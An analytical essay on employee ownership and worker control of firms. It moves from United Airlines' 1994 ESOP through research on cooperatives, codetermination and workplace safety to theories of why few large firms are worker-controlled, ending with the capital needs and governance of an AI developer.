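In July 1994, the most famous American ESOP gave employees of United Airlines 55 percent of its parent company, UAL Corporation, and a few seats on the board. Pilots and machinists accepted pay cuts of roughly 12 to 15 percent, and non-union employees took a cut of 8.25 percent, according to *United Airlines* (Kochan, 1999), a case study written while the plan was running. In return, they received shares and six years of job security. UAL Corporation's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-4 Registration Statement* (1994) estimated the value of the employees' concessions at $4.9 billion.

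The pilots' union had strongly opposed the company's short-lived move into hotels and car rental in the mid-1980s, and it wanted a say in the airline's strategy. The machinists' union mainly wanted secure jobs. The flight attendants stayed out. No one represented the non-union employees in the negotiations, and some of them resented having the plan forced on them.

UAL's new board had twelve members. The pilots' union, the machinists' union, and the salaried and management employees had one director each. Holders of the ordinary public stock elected five, including the chief executive. The remaining four were independent directors, who chose their own successors with the consent of at least one of the two union directors. The unions had picked the original four, including Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

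None of these people were elected with the 55 percent stake. According to UAL Corporation's *Proxy Statement Pursuant to Section 14(a)* (1995), the ESOP's shares carried about 15.1 million votes, against 12.4 million for the public stock, but those votes could not be used to elect directors. Each union elected its director with one special share. Three more special shares elected the director for salaried employees. That director held two of them, and the executive in charge of personnel held the third, under an agreement to vote for whomever an employee panel nominated.

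UAL was a listed company, so its participants had full pass-through voting. The trustee, State Street Bank, also mirrored their instructions when it voted the unallocated shares in the main plan. But participants could not vote for directors, because pass-through voting gives them only the votes their shares carry, and their shares carried none for directors. UAL therefore failed the control-rights test by a wide margin, even though its employees owned most of the company.

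The employees did get strong vetoes. UAL needed special approval to merge, dissolve, buy another American airline, enter a business unrelated to airlines, issue most kinds of new shares, or (with many exceptions) sell more than $200 million of assets in a year. Approval required either three quarters of the board, including at least one union director, or three quarters of the shares voted. If both union directors refused, management could take the proposal to the shareholders, but public stockholders had only 45 percent of the votes. Even if all of them voted in favor, management would still need 30 of the ESOP's 55 percentage points, more than half of the employees' votes.

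The 1995 figures imply that the pilots could have blocked a shareholder vote on their own, since their class of shares had 25.4 percent of all the votes. On the board, though, the machinists' director could supply the one union vote that a proposal needed. This seems to have happened when United tried to buy US Airways around 2000. According to NCEO's *United Airlines, ESOPs, and Employee Ownership*, the pilots did not support the deal, but the machinists' support was enough for the company to go ahead, and the Justice Department then stopped it. NCEO writes that the veto was an obstacle in only this one case. According to a CBS News timeline, however, the workers vetoed a merger with the same airline in 1995, so NCEO may be undercounting.

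The unions also strongly influenced who ran the company. The deal depended on Gerald Greenwald, whom they had proposed as chief executive. In September 1998, the chief operating officer resigned after the board indicated that he had lost the unions' support and would not succeed Greenwald. Airline Business attributes this to a union veto over executive appointments. It is unclear how much of that power was formal, because the 1994 terms required only a majority of the board to approve a new chief executive, after a recommendation from its executive committee. The unions' choice, Jim Goodwin, then led the airline through the failed US Airways deal, which helped bring on its crisis.

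The seats and vetoes did not give employees control over ordinary management or pay. In 1997, after large bonuses for the top 600 executives, the pilots rejected a wage settlement by four to one. Their union's leader at United, who also held its board seat, announced that the pilots would stop cooperating with management on joint projects. The two sides eventually agreed to larger raises and a return to the old wage levels in 2000. Kochan found little change in labor relations overall, although the employees had kept their job security.

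The plan also had an end date, which is very unusual for an ESOP. The company would contribute shares only until 2000, and employees hired after that would get none. In April 2000 both sides agreed not to extend the plan, according to NCEO's *United ESOP to Phase Out; Southwest Airlines Plan Grows* (2000). The employees did not want to make further concessions, and the company would not contribute more shares without concessions.

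The employees still owned their shares when the airline began to fail. United's stock had been falling before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and afterward it lost almost half its remaining value. A committee of six union appointees was in charge of the plan and had told State Street to hold only United stock. State Street did not warn the committee that this might be imprudent until August 2002, when the price was $2.70. State Street began selling in late September, at $2.36, and United declared bankruptcy on December 9.

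Employees sued State Street, claiming that an earlier sale would have saved the plan $540 million. They lost because the court held that a trustee may rely on the market's price. Posner thought they had overlooked a better argument, that the risk to them kept rising as the price fell. Many probably had most of their savings in United stock and could lose their jobs at the same time.

It would be unfair to blame employee ownership for the bankruptcy. As NCEO points out, nearly every other major American airline was losing money too, and US Airways had gone bankrupt without being employee-owned. NCEO concedes that the plan failed to help United the way ESOPs usually help companies. In its view, the unions saw the plan mainly as a way to stop the company from breaking up or outsourcing their work, and management saw it mainly as a way to lower wages.

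In March 2003 State Street's share sales reduced the employees' stake to below 20 percent, the level at which the 1994 terms ended the special vetoes. Those terms let the three employee directors stay on the board even after most of the employees' shares had been sold.

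## Whether worker control changes how workers are treated

United's employees had board seats, vetoes and most of the stock at the same time, so it is hard to say which of these kept their jobs secure. Most research on employee ownership has the same problem. Members of a worker cooperative get control rights and economic rights together, so comparing them with ordinary employees measures the combined effect. ESOP participants usually have a financial stake and little control, while German employees who elect directors have some control and no stake. Comparing all these groups gives a rough idea of the effect of the vote itself, although their firms also differ in size, industry and country.

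### When prices fall

The plywood cooperatives of the Pacific Northwest competed directly with ordinary mills that made the same product, which makes them unusually good to study. Craig and Pencavel (1992), in *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives*, used data on 41 mills in Washington state between 1968 and 1986. Eleven were cooperatives, 21 were unionized, and nine were conventional mills without a union. No mill was large enough to affect the price of plywood, so changes in the price came from outside. For each type of mill, Craig and Pencavel estimated how pay, hours, jobs and output responded, measuring every mill against its own average. According to their estimates, a 10 percent fall in the price of plywood went with roughly these changes:

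| Type of mill | Hourly pay | Hours per worker | Jobs | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative | −9% | No change | No change | −9% |
| Unionized | −2% | −4% | −7% | −18% |
| Conventional, no union | No change | −7% | −6% | −15% |

The estimates for the nine non-union mills are very imprecise, so the comparison with unionized mills is the one to trust.

Suppose a cooperative and a unionized mill each employ 200 people at $10 an hour, and the price of their product falls 10 percent. The cooperative still employs about 199 people, at roughly $9.06 an hour. The unionized mill pays $9.81 an hour, cuts 14 jobs and shortens everyone else's hours by almost 4 percent. Total pay falls about 10 percent at the cooperative and 12 percent at the unionized mill. The cooperative's members share the loss almost equally, since nearly all of them earn the same hourly rate. At the unionized mill,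 more than half of the loss falls on the 14 people who lost their jobs.

Profit sharing alone could explain this. Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006), in *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms*, point out that an ordinary firm's wage is set by the market or a union contract, so the firm responds to a lower price for its product by cutting output and jobs. Members of a cooperative divide whatever the firm earns after its other costs, so a lower price cuts their pay immediately. Members' voting power could also explain it. Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, mentions the argument that members will be reluctant to vote for layoffs if each of them is equally likely to be dismissed. Evidence from the plywood mills can't separate the two explanations because, as Craig and Pencavel (1995) write, virtually all the owners of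 a cooperative mill worked there, and most of the workers were owners.

Italy has far more cooperatives to study. Pencavel and colleagues compared about 2,000 of them with over 150,000 conventional workplaces between 1982 and 1994, and again found less stable pay and more stable employment in the cooperatives. They also followed individual workers over time, but only 2 to 4 percent of the nearly 13,000 observed each year, a few hundred people, belonged to cooperatives.

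Wages in the Italian cooperatives were 14 percent lower on average. Workers may have accepted less in return for a safer job or a say in the business. Or cooperatives may have paid less because the law at the time did not require them to pay the minimum rates in industry-wide union contracts. Many Italian workers could count on those rates whether or not they had a vote at work, so cooperative members did not obviously have the better deal.

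### Members and hired workers

Uruguay's social security records cover every cooperative in the country and show which workers are members. Burdín and Dean (2009), in *New evidence on wages and employment in worker cooperatives*, used these records to study pay and jobs from 1996 to 2005. Their results broadly match those from Italy and the plywood mills.

However, *Workplace Democracy and Job Flows* (2014), which extends the period to 2009, finds that Uruguayan cooperatives create and eliminate members' jobs at low rates and hired workers' jobs at high rates. People in the same firm, with the same managers and market, therefore have very different job security depending on whether they are members. Some of this difference comes from the jobs themselves rather than how the firm treats people, since Uruguayan cooperatives may hire temporary staff for busy seasons. Still, it gives Mondragon's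 many non-members a reason to worry about their job security as well as their lack of a vote.

Burdín reports that workers own individual shares in fewer than 10 percent of the Uruguayan cooperatives. In the rest, members own the assets collectively and have no shares to sell when they leave. Rising share values therefore can't explain why members' jobs are stable at most of these firms. The remaining explanations are members' votes and their claim on current profits, and this evidence can't separate the two because members receive both together.

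### When workers buy their firm

Comparing existing cooperatives with other firms can mislead because they may have been different from the start. Benveniste (2026), in *Buying Out the Means of Production*, partly avoids this problem by studying Italian firms that became cooperatives when their workers bought them. The study compares them with similar firms that restructured in the same year but kept conventional owners. Before the restructuring, pay and the other main outcomes had followed parallel trends in both groups.

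The buyouts lowered base weekly pay by about 9 percent. Members of an Italian cooperative can also receive a "labor dividend", a share of the year's profit. When Benveniste includes these dividends, total pay is 2.4 percent higher than in the comparison firms, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The members exchanged part of a fixed wage for a payment that depends on the firm's profit.

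Pay also became more equal, because base pay fell most for the highest earners. In the average firm, it fell by 12.7 percent at the 90th percentile (the level that only the top tenth of earners exceed), 5.5 percent at the median and 3.5 percent at the 10th percentile. Benveniste found that the pay gap also narrowed among people who worked at the firm both before and after the buyout, so it didn't narrow simply because high earners left.

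The firms also became less hierarchical and were 30.5 percent more likely to have no layer of managers. Cost-cutting alone probably doesn't explain this, because the comparison firms were also restructuring and did not flatten as much.

Cost-cutting alone therefore probably doesn't explain the missing managers. My best guess is the vote, because with one vote each, the lower-paid majority can decide what managers earn and how many the firm needs. But the workers gained ownership and at least two thirds of the votes at the same time, so Benveniste's data can't separate the effect of voting from that of ownership.

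Many of the original workers left, and employment fell by about 36 percent in the year after a buyout. New hiring did not close the gap until the second year. Benveniste thinks most left voluntarily, because joining meant putting their unemployment benefits into a risky firm, but the data don't reliably record their reasons.

Value added per worker was 14 percent higher than in the comparison firms and assets per worker were 21 percent lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit or harm to the business.

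### Survival

Worker-managed firms in Uruguay were less likely to close than conventional ones, even though avoiding layoffs in bad years might be expected to raise that risk. Burdín studied firms founded between 1997 and 2009. To exclude cooperatives in name only, he counted a firm as worker-managed only if it started with at most one hired employee for every five members. Leaving out the smallest firms and allowing for the cooperatives' tax advantages, he found that worker-managed firms had a 29 percent lower risk of closing at any given time. If 10 of every 100 conventional firms closed in a year, about 7 of every 100 similar cooperatives would.

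The records don't show why a firm closed, so a successful firm that another company absorbed could count as a failure, though Burdín thinks this was rare. He suggests the cooperatives last longer because their employment is more stable.

Control may not be the reason, though. Burdín also describes research by Park and colleagues that linked employee ownership to better survival among American public companies. They counted a company as employee-owned if workers held at least 5 percent of its stock, which is far too little to choose a board.

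### A stake without control

Research on ESOPs and other employee shareholding covers many more firms than research on cooperatives. O’Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé (2016), in *Employee ownership and firm performance*, combined 102 samples with 56,984 firms and found a statistically significant but tiny correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and performance. Differences in employee ownership therefore account for about 0.16 percent (0.04 squared) of the variation in performance.

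An average this small can hide larger effects at some firms. Kim and Ouimet (2014), in *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership*, found that ESOPs with less than 5 percent of the shares benefited both employees and shareholders at companies of moderate size. The gains were weaker at companies with very many employees, where each person's effort barely affects the value of their own shares. Some large ESOPs also raised productivity and pay, but the average effect of large ESOPs was small because companies often set them up for reasons other than motivating workers. The gains from the small plans are good evidence that owning shares can help workers who have no real control.

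A Rutgers summary of research using US Census data is more favorable to large stakes. According to *Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity*, adopting an ESOP is associated with a 5.6 to 6.7 percent increase in labor productivity, after allowing for how companies manage their staff. An extra $100,000 of ESOP assets per active employee is associated with about 26 percent higher productivity. I put much less weight on the second result because a productive company's shares are worth more, so its ESOP accounts would be larger even if the plan had no effect on anyone's work.

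NCEO cites a study from the COVID-19 pandemic in which ESOP companies were three to four times as likely as other companies to retain staff. Only 26.9 percent of them cut pay, compared with 57.3 percent of the others. The plywood cooperatives, by contrast, protected jobs by cutting pay. Companies that can avoid both layoffs and pay cuts probably have stronger finances or steadier customers, and it is unclear how much of that the ESOP caused.

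IZA World of Labor's *Does employee ownership improve performance?* draws on more than 100 studies from many countries, which generally link employee ownership to better pay, more stable jobs and longer survival for firms. It describes the effects as widely varied and causation as hard to establish.

### Votes without a stake

Germany's system of codetermination gives employees of large companies seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives, but doesn't give them shares. Benveniste explains that workers' representatives hold a third of the seats in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees. In larger companies they generally hold half, but the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. Codetermination therefore fails the control-rights test even at the largest companies.

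Jäger, Schoefer and Heining studied the one-third rule. Benveniste groups their work with two studies from 2025. One of these covers Finland, where a right to representation in firms with more than 150 workers mostly produced advisory boards with no formal power. The studies in this group found small positive effects or no effects on wages and productivity, and slightly more equal pay. The largest reduction they found in the ratio of 90th-percentile pay to median pay was 1.4 percent, compared with a 7.8 percent reduction from the Italian buyouts.

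Benveniste concludes that something important changes once workers have more than half of the votes. That is plausible, because when workers hold only a third of the board seats, shareholders can outvote them on every question, including managers' pay. But the workers in the Italian buyouts also became owners, and their firms had just been through a restructuring. The larger effect could come from majority control, ownership or the combination of the two. To separate the effects of control and ownership, researchers would need firms whose workers elect most of the board but have no claim on the profits.

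Doucouliagos combined 43 older studies in *Worker Participation and Productivity in Labor-Managed and Participatory Capitalist Firms* and found that codetermination laws were associated with lower productivity, while profit sharing, worker ownership and participation in decisions were associated with higher productivity. The newer studies found no such harm from codetermination, and they deserve more weight because their designs are better at identifying cause and effect.

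### Accidents in the plywood mills

Workplace safety should be a favorable test for worker control. The people who elect a plywood cooperative's board also work next to its saws, so they have a strong reason to want a safe mill.

Accident records don't show that worker control makes work safer. *Safety, Productivity and the Social Relations in Production* (Grunberg, 1986) compared ten plywood cooperatives with four conventional firms and found that the cooperatives had worse safety records. Grunberg attributed the difference to reporting, because cooperatives tended to record too many accidents and conventional firms too few.

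Differences in reporting can reverse a comparison. Suppose a cooperative has 40 injuries in a year and a conventional mill of the same size has 50. If the cooperative records 44, because it includes some doubtful cases, and the conventional mill records 30, the cooperative looks almost 50 percent more dangerous even though it is safer. One possible reason for such a difference is that employees may worry that reporting an injury will annoy the boss, while members of a cooperative help choose theirs. Overreporting could therefore make the cooperatives look worse than they were, but it doesn't show that they were safer than conventional mills.

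A decade later, *The Relationship of Employee Ownership and Participation to Workplace Safety* (Grunberg, Moore and Greenberg, 1996) surveyed 1,285 wood products workers from cooperatives, ESOP companies, and conventional firms with and without unions. On various measures of safety, the cooperatives and ESOP companies did no better than the conventional firms or did worse. Grunberg and colleagues called the results disappointing for advocates of employee ownership.

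Asking workers directly does not remove the reporting problem. Butler and Park (2005), in *Safety Practices, Firm Culture, and Workplace Injuries*, note that conventional mill workers seemed to underreport their accidents in this survey too, while cooperative workers seemed to overreport theirs. The employee-owned firms were also at the greatest risk of cutting jobs, and workers who expect to lose their jobs may file more injury claims. In a reply to the survey, *Employee Ownership, Participation and Workplace Safety*, Kardas (1997) adds that researchers should not assume employee-owned firms give workers a large say in decisions.

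Butler and Park also review research with more encouraging results. In a study of 85 firms, Rooney found fewer reportable injuries where employees took part in decisions, but he did not control for other differences between the firms. Like Grunberg and colleagues, he also did not separate the effect of taking part in decisions from the effect of sharing in the returns. Park separated the two effects in a study of Minnesota injury claims and found fewer claims where workers took part in decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

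Having a direct say over safety may matter more for workers than voting for the board. Eaton and Nocerino, whose work Butler and Park also describe, studied safety committees in New Jersey's public sector. Workplaces with a committee had higher injury rates, probably because the most dangerous workplaces had set up committees first. Committees that involved workers more had better results.

The most favorable evidence on safety comes from ESOPs. In *Establishments Which Adopt ESOPs Generally Become Safer Over Time*, Palis and Kruse (2024) matched federal injury reports from 2016 to 2019 with pension filings. They estimated that workplaces with an ESOP had 9 to 13 percent fewer injuries and illnesses than similar workplaces without one. Among 374 companies that adopted an ESOP during the period, they also found a significant drop in injuries and illnesses in the second year after adoption.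 This result rests on fewer than 374 companies, because only those that adopted one by 2017 could have a second year in the data.

Worker control is unlikely to explain why these workplaces were safer. Five large public companies, including Walmart and Target, account for 44 percent of the ESOP workplaces in the sample, and their employees do not choose the board. Palis and Kruse suggest that lower turnover, better incentives and more employee involvement may explain the difference. Their data come from employers' own reports, so differences in reporting could affect this comparison too.

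### Who joins, and what nobody has compared

People who work in a cooperative have usually chosen to, and Carr and Mellizo, in *Workplace Democracy*, call this self-selection the biggest obstacle to measuring the effects of democratic workplaces. If people who already prefer equal pay and steady jobs join cooperatives, cooperatives will have both even if workers' votes change nothing. Selection also affects which firms become cooperatives, since workers are more likely to buy a company they think they can save. Benveniste's comparison reduces this problem but does not remove it. Some workers learned that a buyout was possible only because an accountant or bankruptcy official told them, which suggests that chance partly determined which firms became cooperatives.

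A laboratory can assign people at random, which a labor market can't. Carr and Mellizo describe an experiment from 2014 in which some groups voted on how the experimenters would pay them for a tedious task. These groups worked harder than groups that had the same pay scheme but no say in choosing it. The experiment separates the effect of control from the effect of money more cleanly than any of the other research, but it measures how hard people work after a vote, so it provides little evidence about how an employer would treat them over several years.

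Research from 2025 and 2026 has better data and better comparison groups than the plywood studies, but it still compares cooperatives or codetermined firms with conventional ones. Very few studies directly compare cooperatives with ESOP companies, and the 1996 safety survey is the main example here. Even a good comparison would leave some doubt about the effect of control, because cooperative members and ESOP participants differ in their economic rights as well as their votes.

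A better test would follow ESOP companies that start letting participants elect the board with one vote each. Workers would gain control while their shares stayed the same, so a change in layoffs, pay gaps or injuries would be much easier to attribute to the vote. Some ESOP companies already let participants vote for directors, so there may be enough companies to try it.

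## Why few large firms are controlled by their workers

Firms controlled by their workers account for less than 1 percent of employment in most countries of North America and Western Europe, according to Skillman and Dow's *Collective Choice and Control Rights in Firms* (2005). In *The Labor-Managed Firm*, Dow describes how skeptics explain this. They argue that competition eliminates inefficient firms, so if worker-controlled firms are rare, they must be inefficient.

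Cooperatives in Uruguay closed less often than conventional firms, and Olsen (2013), in *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation*, concludes from a wider survey that poor performance can't explain why there are so few cooperatives. The reason must be that people rarely start them. But the survival studies cover industries where some people did start cooperatives, so they can't show how one would do at making jet engines. A skeptic could say that nobody tries because it would go badly.

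### Hansmann's theory of who owns firms

In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) explains why workers control few large firms without assuming that cooperatives are bad at producing things. He calls everyone who sells to a firm or buys from it a patron, including workers, lenders, suppliers and customers. A firm's owners are nearly always one class of patron. On this view, an ordinary company is a cooperative of the people who supply its capital.

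Each class of patron faces two kinds of cost. Contracting costs arise when patrons deal with a firm they don't own, which may exploit them because they have nowhere else to go or can't judge what they are getting. Ownership costs come from bearing the firm's risks, supervising its managers and making decisions together. If group *j* owns the firm, the total cost is O(*j*) + the sum of K(*i*, *j*) over every group *i*, where O(*j*) is group *j*'s cost of ownership and K(*i*, *j*) is the cost of contracting with group *i*. Hansmann expects ownership to go to the group for which this total is smallest.

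Suppose investors own a factory. Supervising the managers costs them $2 million a year, and the workers' distrust of the firm costs another $5 million, for a total of $7 million. If the workers owned it, the $5 million would disappear, but disputes among them would cost $6 million and wary lenders would charge an extra $4 million, so investors should own this factory. In a law firm, where the partners do similar work and need little capital, disputes and borrowing might cost only $1 million each, so the lawyers should own it.

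Hansmann relies largely on elimination to explain why employees rarely own large firms. Poor supervision doesn't seem to be the reason, because employees see their managers every day and should supervise them better than scattered shareholders can. Risk doesn't seem decisive either, because families own most American grain farms despite enormous risks. The remaining explanation is the difficulty of making decisions together, which increases as the owners' interests diverge.

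Majority voting can be expensive when members' interests differ. Suppose moving a workshop would cost 51 members of a cooperative $1,000 each and give the other 49 members $10,000 each. The members would vote against the move and forgo a net gain of $439,000. Shareholders would not disagree in this way, because a higher share price benefits every share equally.

The theory fits many of the worker-owned firms that do exist. Their owners tend to do the same job, like the drivers of a bus company, or to use a simple rule to avoid arguments. For example, leading law firms once divided profits among partners strictly by age, and nearly everyone in the plywood cooperatives earned the same hourly rate.

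Law partnerships, however, are weaker evidence than they seem. Hansmann notes that American lawyers may practice only in firms that lawyers own. When Congress overrode similar restrictions for doctors in 1973, many medical practices stopped being partnerships. Hansmann thinks such rules disappear once investor ownership has become more efficient, but the rules may also have preserved some partnerships. Law firms also employ salaried associates who are not owners, so they are more like the firm with 60 members among 200 workers than a cooperative of the whole staff.

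The theory could also explain why ESOP participants have so little say. Hansmann (1998), in *Employee Ownership Of Firms*, argues that employee ownership is efficient in a wide range of firms if control goes to a group of employees with very similar interests. An ESOP covers both machinists and executives, who don't have to agree if a trustee casts the votes. A simpler explanation is that the owners and boards who set up these plans had little reason to give up control, and the law lets them keep it.

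### Why shareholders agree and workers don't

Skillman and Dow think Hansmann's argument is incomplete. Shareholders also want different things, but an investor who dislikes a company's plans can move the money elsewhere at almost no cost, so all they need from the company is a high share price. If workers could trade memberships as easily, the same economic theory implies that they would agree with one another too. Skillman and Dow therefore trace workers' disagreements to the difficulty of changing jobs, which means that a machinist with a mortgage and children in the local school has to care where the workshop is.

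If members can sell their votes, their differing aims make a cooperative vulnerable to takeover. Each member may be willing to sell at some price, and investors who want only profit can buy out enough of them to win control. Workers would find it much harder to take over an investor-owned company, because they would have to agree on what to do with it. A cooperative can prevent such a takeover by barring outsiders from buying memberships, as Ellerman's unsellable vote does.

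The criticism changes Hansmann's explanation more than his predictions. On either account, worker control should be most common where people do similar jobs. Mondragon shows that workers can control a large industrial group even when its members are more varied, but few others have copied it at that scale.

### Founders, lenders and landlords

A founder who starts an ordinary company instead of a cooperative keeps the profits, the votes and the proceeds of a later sale, and can hire a hundred people without sharing any of them. Gonza, Ellerman and Juri make this incentive central to their explanation in *Democratic Ownership*. They add that ordinary shares are the default because founders increasingly rely on venture capital and many hope to sell to a larger company.

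A founder could in principle be paid for the idea by charging workers for their memberships. Dow (2025) explains why this is difficult in *The labor-managed firm, Herbert Gintis, and me*. Workers can't easily tell a good business plan from a bad one, so they will pay only what an average plan is worth. Founders with good plans therefore do better by keeping the company and paying wages. Employees who consider buying an existing firm have a similar problem, since the owner has an incentive to exaggerate its prospects. Any employee who investigates bears the full expense but shares the benefit with everyone.

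Even workers who trust the plan have to pay for the equipment. Dow reviews a model by the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis in which raising this money is the main obstacle. Suppose a cooperative needs $10 million and borrows $9 million of it. The members keep the gains if a risky investment succeeds, but the lender bears most of the loss if it fails. The lender will therefore charge more interest or refuse to lend. If the members put in $5 million instead of $1 million, the loan is safer, but more of their savings depend on the firm that also pays their wages.

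Dow adds that workers leave almost at once if an employer stops paying wages, while a lender who has paid for a cooperative's machine can't respond so quickly. The cooperative's members could wear out the machine, pay themselves the proceeds and default. This is one reason people who supply capital usually want votes along with their claim on the profits.

Decent evidence suggests that capital matters. Podivinsky and Stewart, cited by Dow, studied 90 British manufacturing industries in the early 1980s and found that heavy capital needs and risk discouraged new worker-controlled firms more than new conventional ones. Belloc found fewer new worker-owned firms in Italian manufacturing where capital needs and risk were higher. Neither result rules out Hansmann's explanation, because an industry with expensive machinery may also have a more varied workforce.

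Ellerman instead replies that firms don't have to own their capital. Ellerman and Gonza give the example of the carmaker Packard, which in the 1950s made its car bodies in a Detroit plant leased from Chrysler. Packard managed the plant and owned what it produced, while Chrysler only collected rent. Workers could lease capital in the same way. They are right that owning a factory doesn't by itself give anyone authority over the people inside it. But a landlord also has to trust the tenant, and Dow expects worker-controlled firms to have trouble leasing for the same reason they have trouble borrowing.

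They also don't accept that workers are foolish to keep their savings in their employer. The usual warning against putting all your savings in one investment assumes that the owner can't protect it, they argue, whereas workers who control a firm can watch it closely and respond to trouble. This is more convincing for a cooperative of 30 people than for one of 30,000, where each member has very little influence. Close oversight also couldn't have prevented the fall in air travel after September 11. Their more practical suggestion is for an ESOP to keep buying back its oldest shares from current workers, who could then invest some of the money elsewhere.

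Olsen points out that none of these explanations shows why workers don't convert existing firms more often, which would avoid many of the difficulties of starting one. Gonza and colleagues answer that most cooperative conversions happen all at once, and that a firm's assets are rarely enough to secure a loan for the whole price. ESOPs and British employee ownership trusts solved this by paying the seller gradually out of profits. Britain had more than 1,650 worker-owned businesses by October 2023, nine years after it introduced these trusts. This is good evidence that financing was holding employee ownership back, but much weaker evidence about worker control, because most of these plans and trusts don't guarantee employees a vote in board elections.

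### The horizon problem

Economists who studied the worker-managed firms of socialist Yugoslavia noticed another difficulty with investment, called the horizon problem. Workers had no personal claim on profits that the firm reinvested, so those who expected to leave soon would undervalue anything that paid off slowly.

Suppose a cooperative with 100 members is considering a machine that costs $1.5 million, lasts 15 years and earns an extra $200,000 a year. It earns $3 million in total, twice what it costs (ignoring interest). The cooperative would pay for it by holding back $15,000 of each member's profit, and each member would then receive $2,000 a year until they leave. Someone who stays all 15 years gets $30,000 back, but someone who leaves after five gets only $10,000 and loses $5,000. A member needs to stay seven and a half years to break even, so if most expect to leave sooner, they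 will vote against a good investment. They may also prefer to take this year's profits in cash and borrow for the machine, which makes the cooperative more dependent on lenders.

Mondragon's cooperatives deal with this problem through individual capital accounts. When the cooperative holds back $15,000 of a member's profit, it records most or all of that amount as a debt to her and repays it after she leaves. In the example, the cooperative would set aside $100,000 a year to recover the cost of the machine and pay the other $100,000 to its members, $1,000 each. The member who leaves after five years would get $5,000 in profit and her $15,000 back.

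Mondragon also keeps a collective account that belongs to no one, as a reserve against losses. Ellerman and Gonza give the example of crediting 80 percent of retained profits to members and 20 percent to the reserve. With that split, the departing member would get back $12,000 of her $15,000.

| How the cooperative treats the $15,000 | Gain or loss after 5 years | Gain after 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
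| No individual claim | −$5,000 | $15,000 |
| Account credited in full | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Account credited at 80 percent | $2,000 | $12,000 |

Ellerman and Gonza call a member's account debt because its size does not affect the member's vote or share of the profits.

The accounts have limits. After five years the cooperative has recovered only $500,000 of the machine's cost, enough to pay 33 departing members in full. If half the members left at once, it would have to borrow or delay the payments. The accounts also return only what members put in, not a share of later profits. If the machine earned nothing until its sixth year, our departing member would break even and have no financial reason to support buying it. Since the money comes from members' own profits, the accounts do little for a firm that needs a lot of capital before it makes a profit.

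### Control without ownership

If workers can't supply the capital, perhaps they could have the votes while investors keep the shares. The political theorist David Ciepley argues that nothing in property law prevents this, because a corporation owns its assets and shareholders own only stock. A charter could therefore let employees elect the board without taking anything that shareholders own.

Gonzalez-Ricoy (2019), in *Ownership and control rights in democratic firms*, accepts that workers could legally control a firm owned by shareholders, but doubts that this would work in a large company. His first objection is that the workers' control might not be real. Shareholders could sell their shares all at once or close the firm, and workers would vote to avoid this even if no shareholder threatened it. A secret ballot wouldn't help, because workers would fear how shareholders might react to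 the result, rather than anyone finding out how they voted.

A sell-off by shareholders hurts a company mainly when it has to raise more capital. The share price falls, but other investors buy the shares and the company's cash stays the same. A profitable firm with little debt could therefore ignore a sell-off that would ruin a growing one, unless its shareholders also had the power to dissolve it.

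Gonzalez-Ricoy's second objection applies where workers do have real control. Employees on fixed salaries lose less in a bad year than shareholders do, so they may use their votes at the shareholders' expense. If 1,000 workers voted themselves a $10 million raise, each would gain $10,000 and the shareholders would pay for all of it. Fear of losing their jobs would restrain them somewhat, particularly if they had skills that other employers didn't value. Profit sharing would restrain them more, but he argues that the temptation remains if only part of their pay depends on profits, and that if all of it does, they are more or less owners.

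He supports the first objection with evidence from Germany, where several older studies found that employees' board seats had little or no effect on pay. After the 1976 law gave workers half the seats in large companies, some companies split into units with fewer than 2,000 employees to avoid it. Others moved decisions to committees where workers had fewer seats, or to the shareholders' meeting. He treats this evidence cautiously, since German unions settle many questions through industry-wide bargaining instead.

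It deserves even more caution than he gives it, because German employees have never had a majority, owing to the chair's tie-breaking vote. The German record shows that shareholders will work hard to avoid sharing control, but not what would happen if workers had most of the votes and none of the shares. His argument is strongest as a warning that investors will charge for the risk, which matters most to firms that need a lot of their money.

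### A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars

Few firms need as much capital as AI developers do. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion in a single round, partly to buy more computing power. A cooperative with 10,000 members would need $6.5 million from each to raise that much. A membership fee of $2,000, the top of the range Ellerman suggests, would raise $20 million in total.

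*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's October filing to sell shares to the public, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. The $10 billion difference would come to $1 million per member, which is more manageable than the full amount but still far more than most workers could invest.

Anthropic has also rented much of its capital, roughly as Ellerman recommends. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. But a company that builds a data center for a tenant has to believe the tenant will pay for years, and Anthropic's unspent cash presumably helps persuade such companies. So renting doesn't free a developer from investors, because it may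 need their money in the bank before anyone will rent to it on this scale.

Anthropic couldn't have replaced its investors' money with reinvested profits. Mowshowitz reports that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026, 6 percent of what it raised in May. Even if it had credited all of that to individual capital accounts, it would have needed outside money for the other 94 percent.

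The assumption that investors insist on votes looks weaker. Anthropic's proposed listing would give seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through one special share, and a trust would elect most of the board, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Public investors would get no ordinary control. If they buy anyway, a developer could plausibly sell shares that carry little power to people who expect the price to rise. Investors may be more comfortable with founders who own a lot of stock than with a salaried workforce that could vote itself raises. But AI developers often pay their staff partly in equity, so workers would lose money along with investors if the share price fell, which weakens González-Ricoy's second objection.

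However, equity creates the problem that Hansmann emphasizes, because employees hold very different amounts of it. Suppose a six-month delay to a new model would cut the share price by 5 percent. An early engineer with $40 million in shares would lose $2 million, while a recent recruit with $200,000 would lose $10,000. With one vote each, they might disagree about the delay even if they agreed about the danger. Voting by shares would decide the vote in the engineer's favor, but the company would then fail the control-rights test.

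Employees may also have different time horizons. A listing could let some of them sell shares they have earned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Those who plan to sell soon would care most about the share price over the next few months, while recent recruits would care most about the years after that. Selling would also let employees spread their savings across other investments, so a delay would cost them less.

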